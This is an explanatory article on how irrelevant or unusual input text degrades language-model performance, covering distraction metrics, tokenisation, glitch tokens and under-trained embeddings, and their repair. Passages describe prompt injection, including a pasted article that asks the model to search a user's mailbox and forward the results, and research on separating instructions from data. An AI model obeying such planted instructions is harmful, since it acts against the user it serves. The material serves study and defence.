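# Irrelevant or unusual text that distracts language models from their instructions

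## What it means for text to distract a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People give it a task by including an instruction in that text, usually followed by the material the instruction applies to. Real inputs also contain other text, such as web pages from a search, old messages, log files and stray text from copying and pasting. Some of this extra text is irrelevant to the task but still makes models do worse at it. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of this weakness, which it called "distractibility", using school arithmetic questions with an irrelevant statement added.

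Suppose a user asks a model to translate a short email into French. The email tells Claire that the meeting has moved to Thursday at three and asks her to bring the signed contract. Current models do this easily. Now suppose the email also contains some extra text.

The distracting text might be a rare string, such as "fortawesome" in the signature. A correct model copies it letter for letter, as it would a product code, and translates the rest. It might also be 500 closing brackets under the signature, typed by accident. The rest of the French translation should stay the same, but keeping the brackets is a matter of taste, so a fair scorer accepts the output with or without them. An invisible character, such as a zero-width space in the middle of "contract", should not affect the translation at all.

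How a model should handle an irrelevant paragraph depends on where the paragraph appears. If the email being translated contains a few lines about houseplants, the model should translate them too, because they are part of the email, and its translation of the sentences about Thursday and the contract should stay the same. If the lines about houseplants are in another document that the software fetched, the model should leave them out.

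Last, the email might end with the leftover note "output as JSON" (JSON is a format that programs use to exchange data). The model should translate the note as part of the email and answer in plain French. If the user had typed the same words next to "translate this email", they would be an instruction, and the model should obey them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. Text that a user pastes in without quotation marks is harder to handle because it looks like the user's own words. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's mailbox and forward the results. The model should write the summary, mention the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. By that standard, a model that translates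 Claire's email and adds a line asking about the JSON note has also done its job. An August 2026 revision dealt mainly with other matters, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### Distraction as a difference between two runs

Distraction is a paired difference. A tester runs the same task twice, once clean and once with added text that should not change the answer, and subtracts:

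$$\text{distraction} = \text{accuracy}(\text{clean input}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{same input with a distractor})$$

If a model translates 95 of 100 emails correctly, but only 88 of them after a row of brackets is added to each, distraction is measured as 7 percentage points. Testing the same emails both ways matters because a low score on the emails with brackets alone could also mean that the model is bad at French or that the emails are hard.

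Deciding which text "should not change the answer" takes care. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before the unfinished line "The capital of Germany is" and measured the model's logit, or raw score, for "Berlin" as the next word. Only the added sentence changed between tests.

| Text placed in front | Kind | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
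| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | contains the answer | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | related | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | random | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | irrelevant | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | irrelevant | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | false | −2.6 |

Only the random and irrelevant rows are distractors. The sentence about Munich offers a competing answer, and a model that takes it into account is arguably using its input. The sentence about Paris has no information on Germany, but it helps by demonstrating the pattern of the task. If the scores of all other words stay the same, a drop of 1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third, and a drop of 2.3 cuts them to a tenth. The longer remark about computers therefore lowered the odds nearly as much as the false statement did. This is only one example, and a lower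 score doesn't always reduce accuracy, because "Berlin" can lose most of its odds and still be the most likely word.

Accuracy can also stand still while a good deal changes underneath. Suppose that filler turns eight right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into right ones. Distraction is then zero, although sixteen answers have flipped. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in practice. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question, and sampled 20 answers with the filler and 20 without. For question *i*, write Δ*ᵢ* for accuracy with filler minus accuracy without (the sign is the reverse of distraction). Besides the plain average, they computed the average size of the change, whichever way it went:

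$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

They also averaged the loss over the worst-hit tenth of the questions. Some questions will look worse on a second run by chance alone, so they used the clean answers to estimate how much of the loss was due to chance and subtracted it.

The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, its average rose by 0.3 points, but its score on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 10. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.6 points on average on the same exam and 47.3 on its worst tenth. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on a set of hard science questions when given added text that contained no information. These models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the instability without removing it. The figures therefore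 probably overstate the effect for users of reasoning models, but they are a good reason not to treat an average change near zero as evidence of no effect.

Published figures also differ in how they calculate the drop in score. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the drop from the clean score to the score under the worst of several alterations in a group, which by construction is larger than the average drop across the group. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as openly downloadable models did under some kinds of alteration, and GPT-5, in its minimal thinking mode, had the largest absolute declines. Some of those alterations, such as typos, damage the question itself, so they are related to distraction but not quite the same thing.

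### Failing the task and doing a different one

A fall in accuracy can mean that the model did its task badly or that it did a different task. With the brackets in place, it might translate badly by skipping the sentence about the contract, slipping back into English, or stopping halfway. With "output as JSON" in place, it might competently do a task nobody set, returning a JSON record of the sender, the day and the time with no French in it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an outsider plants the competing instruction on purpose.

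To catch this redirection, testers also need to count how often the output carries out the other task. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) used a test built this way. The test places an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or inside the material, and a model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

A language model can evidently lose track of the question even when the distracting text contains no competing task. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the mistakes GPT-5.4 made where made-up words lowered its performance most. Solving the wrong problem accounted for 6.3% of the mistakes on MMLU-Pro, where 61.6% were calculation errors, and for 19.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The made-up words were random letters, so they gave the model no other task to follow.

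### From characters to tokens to numbers

Text can distract a language model partly because the model never receives it as a person sees it. A separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted from a data compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*.

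Their example is a toy word list with *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. The algorithm splits every word into characters, adds an end-of-word mark, and counts neighbouring pairs. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. No pair is more frequent, so the algorithm merges the two into a new symbol, "es". In the next count, "es" and "t" occur together nine times, so the algorithm merges them into "est". A third merge attaches the end-of-word mark. The next merges join "l" and "o", which occur together seven times, and then "lo" and "w". Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the developers choose how many merges to make.

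To encode new text, the tokeniser starts from the smallest pieces and applies the merges in the order it learned them. After the five merges above, *lowest*, which was not in the list, becomes two tokens, "low" and "est". *Lower* becomes "low", "e", "r" and the end mark. Frequent strings end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in fragments. The procedure always splits the same text in the same way. This split is called the canonical tokenisation, although other sequences of tokens would spell the same text. A zero-width space inside "contract" separates letters that the tokeniser would otherwise have joined, so the model receives different tokens for a word that looks unchanged on the screen.

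The model then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, in a table. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, used lists of 512 numbers and added a pattern to each list to mark the token's position. Embeddings start out meaningless and training adjusts them, so a token whose embedding was rarely adjusted can keep a useless one. Researchers call these glitch tokens, and "fortawesome" from the email signature is an example. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows a model describing "fortawesome" as a fort-building game. When the name was written "fort awesome", with a space, the model mentioned the icon library it belongs to.

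### Attention as a weighted average

Up to this point each token stands alone. Attention is the step that lets one position draw on others. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

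For a single position with query *q*, this amounts to a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

The product of *q* and *kᵢ* scores how well token *i* matches the position's query. Dividing by the square root of *dₖ*, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax, the fraction on the right, turns the scores into weights. A model does this in parallel in many units called attention heads, and repeats it layer after layer.

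Softmax weights are never negative and always sum to one, so, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out, a model cannot lower them all at once, even when no token deserves attention. (Much of the spare weight tends to land on one position, usually the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.) Every added token also adds a term to the softmax denominator. Suppose a model is about to write the French for "contract", and the English word scores 5 while fifty other tokens score 0. The word gets 75% of the weight. Adding 500 brackets that also score 0 cuts its share to 21%, but if the model has learned to score brackets at −5, the share is still 74%. How much the added text dilutes attention therefore depends on the scores the model learned to give it in training.

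### One sequence, and a boundary the model has to learn

Developers train language models in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it further on conversations so that it answers requests instead of merely continuing them. Each message in these conversations has a role. A system message, usually at the start, contains instructions for how the model should behave. A user message contains a person's request, and an assistant message contains the model's reply. Many systems add a tool role for search results and other program output. OpenAI also separates its own system messages from those of the developer who builds an application. System messages take priority over developer messages, which take priority over user messages.

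The model receives the messages from all roles as one string of tokens. A set of formatting rules called a chat template joins the messages and marks where each begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens." Developers partly choose where the instruction ends and the material begins. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two options for a Japanese model: put the instruction in the system message and the material in the user message, or put the instruction in the user message and give the material its own role. The developers chose the second.

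In the email task, "translate this email into French" and "output as JSON" arrive in the same stream, often in the same user message with no role marker between them. Zverev and colleagues point out that a conventional model gives a token the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to material, so the model has to learn in training to tell the two apart from context. Text from the web has no labels marking which is which. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that models track who said what from a mixture of cues, including markers, formatting, and the style and meaning of the words. David C writes more bluntly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there is "only ever 'next token'" inside the model.

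Zverev and colleagues also tested marking the boundary between instructions and material in the embeddings, so that models did not have to learn it from context alone. They rotated the embeddings of all tokens in the material by a fixed angle, so that "output" in an instruction and "output" in an email became different lists of numbers, and then trained the models on ordinary examples of instructions. These models scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher at keeping the two apart than standard models with the same training, even though the standard models' inputs had special markers around each block and a sentence explaining which block was which. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 52,000 training examples. Large commercial models get far more training in telling instructions from material, so the gain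 there might well be smaller.

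## Where rare, poorly learned tokens come from and how they are found

Strings like "fortawesome" cause trouble because developers build a language model in two steps and often use different text for each. They first run byte-pair encoding on a sample of text to fix the vocabulary, then train the model, sometimes years later and in another organisation. A string that was common in the sample gets its own token, but if it hardly occurs in the training text, the model learns almost nothing about that token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens "under-trained" and keep "untrained" for those that clearly never occurred in training.

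### How a string gets a token and then disappears

Byte-pair encoding counts neighbouring symbols regardless of their source, so a string repeated often enough in a single file can become a token. Land and Bartolo could trace some cases in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, because its developers published the text used to train the tokeniser. Several very long tokens of run-together Latin placeholder text came from one document showing how long a variable name can be in Java. The token "BjKPZFq" came from a document of encoded data, and "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a Swiss German dialect, came from a file of solutions to a Wordle game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2, and attributed this to tokenisers fitting too closely to a few large code collections.

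The merging procedure itself also produces tokens that go unused. In the toy word list from the previous section, five merges produced "es", "est", "est" with an end mark, "lo" and "low". After these merges, every "es", plain "est" and "lo" in the list is part of a longer token. These three tokens therefore no longer occur in the text that created them, but they stay in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies also contain such tokens. GPT-2's includes " TheNitrome" (with a leading space), which is a fragment of the longer token " TheNitromeFan".

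Other tokens could never have appeared in the training data. Some vocabularies have a token for every possible byte, including eleven of the highest bytes, which UTF-8, the standard text encoding, never uses. Cohere's Command R model had over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that its tokeniser never produced.

Models that share a tokeniser show how much the choice of training text matters. Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% or so of each vocabulary and counted how many tokens failed a test of whether the model could produce them:

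| Tokeniser | Model | Failed, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser on the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained the model on the same collection. OLMo's developers reused the tokeniser but trained on different text, and their model had nearly 18 times as many failures. The models also differ in size and training settings, among other things, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of changing the training text. Still, the two models that reused GPT-2's vocabulary also had more failures than GPT-2 itself.

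### What happens to an embedding that training rarely reaches

Training changes a model's numbers a little after each batch of text. Many developers also apply weight decay, a small constant pull towards zero that keeps the numbers from growing too large. In its simplest form, one step changes a token's input embedding *e* like this:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,e_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here *η* is the learning rate (the step size), *λ* is the strength of the weight decay, and *g* is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the embedding would most increase the prediction error. If the token does not occur in the batch, the gradient is zero. Without weight decay, the embedding then stays at the random values it started with. With weight decay, a token that never occurs in *T* steps ends up with:

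$$e_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T e_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the embedding shrinks to about 5% of its original length and still points in a random direction. In practice, the learning rate changes during training. The embedding contains no information about the string's spelling or meaning, so the model can fail to copy the string even when it appears in the prompt.

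How small an untrained token's embedding gets depends on choices that developers seldom document. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to all embeddings, and those of its untrained tokens are close to zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to the embeddings used in the current training step, so the unused ones stay small but don't shrink to zero. The first version of OLMo didn't apply weight decay to embeddings.

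A different process takes place at the output end. Most of the models that Land and Bartolo examined have a second table, with an output embedding *wᵢ* for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each *wᵢ* by *h*, the list of numbers it has computed for the current position, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities *pᵢ*. The gradient for each output embedding is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

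where *L* is the prediction error and *yᵢ* is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. For a token that is never correct, every step pushes *wᵢ* a little way against *h*. All unused tokens get much the same push, so their output embeddings end up pointing in roughly the same direction, and the model learns to give all of them very low scores. An under-trained token is therefore hard to read and also hard to write.

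Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use the same embedding table for input and output, which researchers call tied embeddings. In these models, training still updates an unused token's embedding through the output, so it won't necessarily shrink to zero.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Researchers first came across these tokens by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, were working on a way to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. They sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into groups, many of which contained related words. To see what each group was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre, but they kept getting the same few unrelated strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

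They found that many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Their first guess, that these tokens' embeddings had the smallest norms (lengths as vectors), was wrong.

Web searches for the strings found little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about them. It could not repeat them, returning " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model replied with evasions, insults and the spelling of other words. To find more cases, the researchers asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then passed the few thousand doubtful ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens, of which 241 were mostly pieces of ordinary words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". They classed the other 133 as "truly weird". ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed by 14 February 2023.

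Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation, which was that the tokeniser came from raw web text, while OpenAI chose the training text more carefully. The strings' origins fit this explanation. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) they traced several to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. Its most active members had posted so often that their usernames became tokens. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "quickShip" came from an online shop's code, and ten tokens came from the video game Kerbal Space Program. The Japanese for "thirty-one" probably got its token from a mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons, which once had a dungeon sponsored by the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

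*Glitch Token Catalog*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, counted the files containing each string in OpenWebText, a 20,610-file re-creation of GPT-2's training data. "EStreamFrame" was in none of them, "UCHIJ" in 5 and " practition" in 13. "@#&" was in 25 files. In 24 it appeared at most four times, as censored swearing, and in the other it appeared 3,299 times, from a script for a Minecraft add-on.

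But ".[", which was also on the 2023 list, was in 20,604 of the files, so rarity cannot explain every case. The catalogue suggests that the explanation is how useful a token is in context, since a model learns in training to largely ignore tokens that do not help predict the following text. This hypothesis has not been tested directly. Some punctuation may also have been on the list only because asking a model to repeat a string is a poor test for punctuation.

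Nearness to the average embedding is not a reliable sign across models either. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the odd tokens lay near the average in the small version of GPT-2 and in GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from the average and a typical token was 1.0 away. In GPT-2 XL, the odd tokens tended to lie as far from the average as possible. The researchers suggested that rarely used embeddings stay close to their starting values, and that these values differed between the models. If so, a token's distance from the average depends on how developers set up and trained the model.

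### Finding the tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned the search into a procedure that works across models. The first step uses only the tokeniser. The program converts each token to text and tokenises that text again. If the result differs from the original token, ordinary text can never produce that token. The program sets aside these unreachable tokens, along with tokens that hold only part of a character, because a normal test prompt can't contain them.

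Next it computes an indicator from the weights. Where the input and output tables are separate, the indicator is simply the norm of the input embedding, and a small norm is suspicious. Where they are tied, it uses the shared direction of unused tokens. The researcher picks a set *R* of entries that are known to be unused, such as placeholders, and averages their embeddings:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} w_i$$

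The indicator for every other token is its cosine distance from that average, which is close to zero when the two point the same way:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

In the last step, the program prompts the model to test the most suspicious 2% of tokens. It builds repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and confirms a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

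Land and Bartolo could check the indicators on OLMo because its developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. The indicators tracked those counts closely across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompting test on nearly the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens. Testing only the top 2% had caught more than 90% of them.

All the tested models had under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. This is probably an undercount, because the 1% threshold is strict and some tokens that pass the test still cause errors in use.

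The method needs the weights, which most companies keep private, but a vocabulary can be enough to find tokens worth testing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share most of their vocabulary with several open models, so Land and Bartolo tried the tokens that had failed in those models. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Anthropic's Claude 2, they used a published tokeniser to look for long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these, such as "CandidateFaciNum", caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none had any effect in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokeniser.

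The same measurements can help developers compare tokenisers before training a large model. *MUTANT* (2025) trained two versions of a small Llama model whose vocabularies shared the first 90% of entries. One tokeniser filled the rest with more word pieces, and the other with tokens that span several words. Using dummy tokens as the reference for "unused", the researchers found far fewer suspicious tokens in the second version. Word pieces added late in the merging process are apparently the most likely to go unused.

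### Short and long embeddings in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, uses the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens as GPT-4o and GPT-5. Outsiders can therefore search its embeddings for tokens that GPT-5 may have learned poorly. An analysis in September 2025 found that about 936 of the embeddings formed a separate group with very small norms, around 2. Nearly all of them belonged to reserved entries or single bytes. Weight decay shrinks the embeddings of tokens that never occur in training.

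The odd strings had long embeddings. Among English tokens, the longest embeddings belonged to ordinary ones such as " accordingly" and " code", with norms near 245. Among tokens in other scripts, the longest included Chinese advertisements for lotteries and pornography and pieces of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, with norms of about 195 to 214. GPT-5 had trouble with some of these. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", *ауааԥсыра*, it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The related meaning suggests that the model had learned some of the string's meaning in training but not its spelling.

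Tokens with short embeddings probably never occurred in training, while those with long embeddings must have received updates, so they occurred at least sometimes, but too rarely or in too few contexts for the model to learn them properly. GPT-5 could correctly translate some of the Chinese strings, which also suggests that they occurred in its training data. In GPT-J, by contrast, the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among those nearest the average, as expected if training had hardly changed it. A search for short embeddings would find the reserved entries in gpt-oss but miss the lottery advertisements.

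This interpretation depends on training details that OpenAI has not published, including how it applied weight decay. A token's norm also reflects several factors, such as how often the token occurs and how late in training it last occurred, so the norm is good evidence for which tokens to examine but weaker evidence of what happened to them in training.

The output table gives a different picture. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed it without running the model at all. The method uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table *W* as a product of three matrices, *USVᵀ*, so as to pick out its most important directions. Each token *i* then gets a score:

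$$\text{score}_i = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{ik}|$$

The terms *SₖUᵢₖ* are the coordinates of the token's output embedding along those directions. The score sums their absolute values, so it is low only if the embedding is short. This makes it similar to Land and Bartolo's norm test, applied to output embeddings.

Miyashita flagged every token whose output embedding was more than two standard deviations shorter than the mean. In the larger gpt-oss model, 9,819 tokens were flagged, or 4.88% of the vocabulary. The reserved entries had the shortest embeddings, at about 0.63 against a mean of 9.95. Just above them, at about 0.87, were Chinese lottery advertisements and a token that Chinese and Japanese users already knew as a glitch token. Strings of this kind have unusually long input embeddings. One possible reason for the difference is that the model was given this text as input more often than it had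 to predict it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

The 9,819 tokens are only candidates. The cutoff is a rule of thumb that Miyashita did not test against labelled glitch tokens, and some of the flagged tokens may be rare but usable.

Patterns in a model's weights can also give a false impression of its training text. Miyashita found that one of the tightest clusters in Gemma consisted of old English spellings with the long s, such as "itſelf", and concluded that old books had a dominant influence on the model. Land and Bartolo had found that some of Gemma's under-trained tokens contain the long s, and by their account, under-trained tokens should cluster together. The tight cluster could therefore mean that Gemma saw very little of this text.

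### Polluted Chinese tokens

The Chinese advertisements are numerous enough to be a separate problem. *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had six experts label the long Chinese tokens, those with more than two characters, in the vocabulary that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share. It reports that more than 23% of these concern pornography or online gambling. The exact proportion is unclear, because the paper's breakdown by category gives about 41%, with 219 tokens for adult content and 459 for gambling. Other vocabularies have far lower shares. A detector trained on the experts' labels found 48 polluted tokens of all kinds in Alibaba's Qwen models (1.0%), 17 in DeepSeek-V3 (0.17%) and none in GPT-4's older vocabulary.

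The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to explain and repeat both normal and polluted tokens:

| Model | Explained: normal | Explained: polluted | Repeated: normal | Repeated: polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful control because its older vocabulary has no tokens for these phrases, so it receives them in smaller, familiar pieces. It repeated every phrase, so the phrases themselves are evidently not hard to copy. But it explained them less well than normal phrases, so the newer models' trouble with explaining them probably comes partly from slang and obscure names.

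Zhang and colleagues suggest that spam was common in the pre-training text but missing from the later stages of training. They found one news page in mC4, a public collection of web text, that had spam above and below its normal articles. One gambling token appeared 67 times in that spam. A model trained on pages like this could learn that one spam phrase follows another without learning what any of them means. That would explain why the models sometimes responded to one polluted token with another.

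Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much spam the training text contained. Byte-pair encoding numbers its tokens roughly in order of frequency, so a token's number indicates roughly how common the string was. They fitted this relationship on public text collections and tested it on mC4, where they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that web pages related to one pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text, and that her name occurred 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". To check this, they mixed such pages into the Pile in that proportion and built a new tokeniser. Her name became token 181,497, close to its actual number of 185,946 in GPT-4o's tokeniser.

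The check is persuasive evidence about the text used to build the tokeniser, but much weaker evidence about the text used to train the model, because a token's number is fixed before training starts. OpenAI may have filtered out much of the spam before training, which would itself create under-trained tokens.

### Similar symptoms from ordinary text

A short string can also trigger strange output for reasons unrelated to rare tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (July 2026), a LessWrong post, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. The model often wrote what looked like somebody else's message to a chatbot, and some users feared that they were seeing other people's private conversations. The post attributes the replies to the model continuing the prompt as if it were unfinished text, as models do before developers train them to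 hold conversations.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, tested a related trigger with over 1,300 requests. Three hyphens alone, which mark a dividing line in the formatting language Markdown, produced replies averaging 1,326 tokens, including whole stories and essays. Two hyphens produced a short note that the message looked empty. When the input was the start of a document header ending in the word "post", some replies continued the user's text by beginning with "_id", which turned "post" into "post_id".

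Three hyphens are among the most common strings, and a model will have seen them many times in the middle of documents. The trouble here seems to come from what the model learned about the string, whereas with " SolidGoldMagikarp" there was hardly anything to learn from. Opus 5 wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts with no system message, but in none of 24 with a one-line system message saying that it was chatting with a user. Such a reminder would have added nothing for ChatGPT, which failed on " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

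The samples were small, and nobody outside Anthropic has the weights needed to inspect the embeddings. The behaviour has also become harder to study. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) found it largely confined to Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August.

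## What rare tokens do to a task and how they are repaired

A token's embedding can suggest that a model learned it badly, but the model has to be tested on the token to see whether it causes errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used three tests that later researchers have kept. The model must repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the characters, and count its characters. For "Hello", the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the tests.

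The tests are harder than they look because the model receives a token as one unit, with no visible letters. It can repeat a token just by recognising it and writing it again, but to spell it or count its characters, it must have learned the letters in training. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports some failures by DeepSeek-V3, a 685-billion-parameter model. It repeated "Azalera" as "saysay", counted two characters in "ennettuna" and spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". Since "ispiele" is the end of *Beispiele*, German for "examples", the model had apparently learned something of its meaning but not its letters.

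### How many tokens fail

Tang and colleagues, who reported the "fortawesome" case, published results in October 2026 for every entry in the vocabularies of ten open models. The share that failed at least one test ran from 11.86% in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B. Their counts also give the share under stricter definitions:

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repeating | Fails repeating or spelling | Fails any of the three |
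|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Even the rates in the repeating column are far above the 0.1% to 1% of most vocabularies that Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained. Part of the gap arises because Tang and colleagues tested fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo set aside. The behavioural tests also catch many ordinary tokens. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of all tokens in three collections of instructions and chats, which could hardly be true of strings that models almost never see. Nearly half of GPT-4's glitch tokens consisted only of punctuation and other symbols. When asked to repeat *wurden*, a common German verb form, Llama-2-13B wrote *werden*. The symptoms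 also include GPT-4's refusal to repeat an insult.

The count depends on the wording of the test as well. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B to repeat every token and found 6,425 failures. Fan and colleagues found 4,743 in the same model. They had first removed 229 tokens that no ordinary prompt can test, but most of the difference probably comes from their prompt, which already contained the start of the answer, "Here is the repeated string".

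Counting characters is the most doubtful of the three tests, since language models also miscount letters in ordinary words. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the tokens Tang and colleagues detected fail only this test. They defend it by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes, so the failures seem to come from particular tokens rather than a general weakness at counting. This argument is only partly convincing, because short tokens are easier to count and a fair comparison would match tokens by length. The Qwen models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably hurts counting more than copying.

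A second, stronger but narrower defence is that when Tang and colleagues compared four repair methods, the ranking was the same with or without the counting test. The choice of definition therefore has little effect on which repair works best, though it considerably changes how many tokens count as broken. The repeating column is the safer guide to that number.

### Harm to the token and harm to the task

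If "fortawesome" appears in the signature of Claire's email, a model might garble the signature but still translate the sentences about Thursday and the contract correctly. An error would do more harm in a question about the icon library itself, because the whole answer depends on that word. Li and colleagues describe a similar case with Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It answered correctly about the games studio Nitrome when the prompt had "The Nitrome" with a space. Without the space, the words became the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

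Tang and colleagues measured this kind of harm with 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens for each of five models. One task asked a question about something whose name contained the token, and another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged only whether the answer was relevant. The second task was to copy out a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly. In the third, the string was the name of a variable or function, and the model had to finish the code using it correctly. Their own repair, GlitchPatch, gives the model the same string in other tokens:

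| Task | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Code with the string as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 67.8% |

Some of these inputs are probably difficult however the tokeniser splits them, so the 22.6-point gain is a better measure of the harm than the 45.2% alone.

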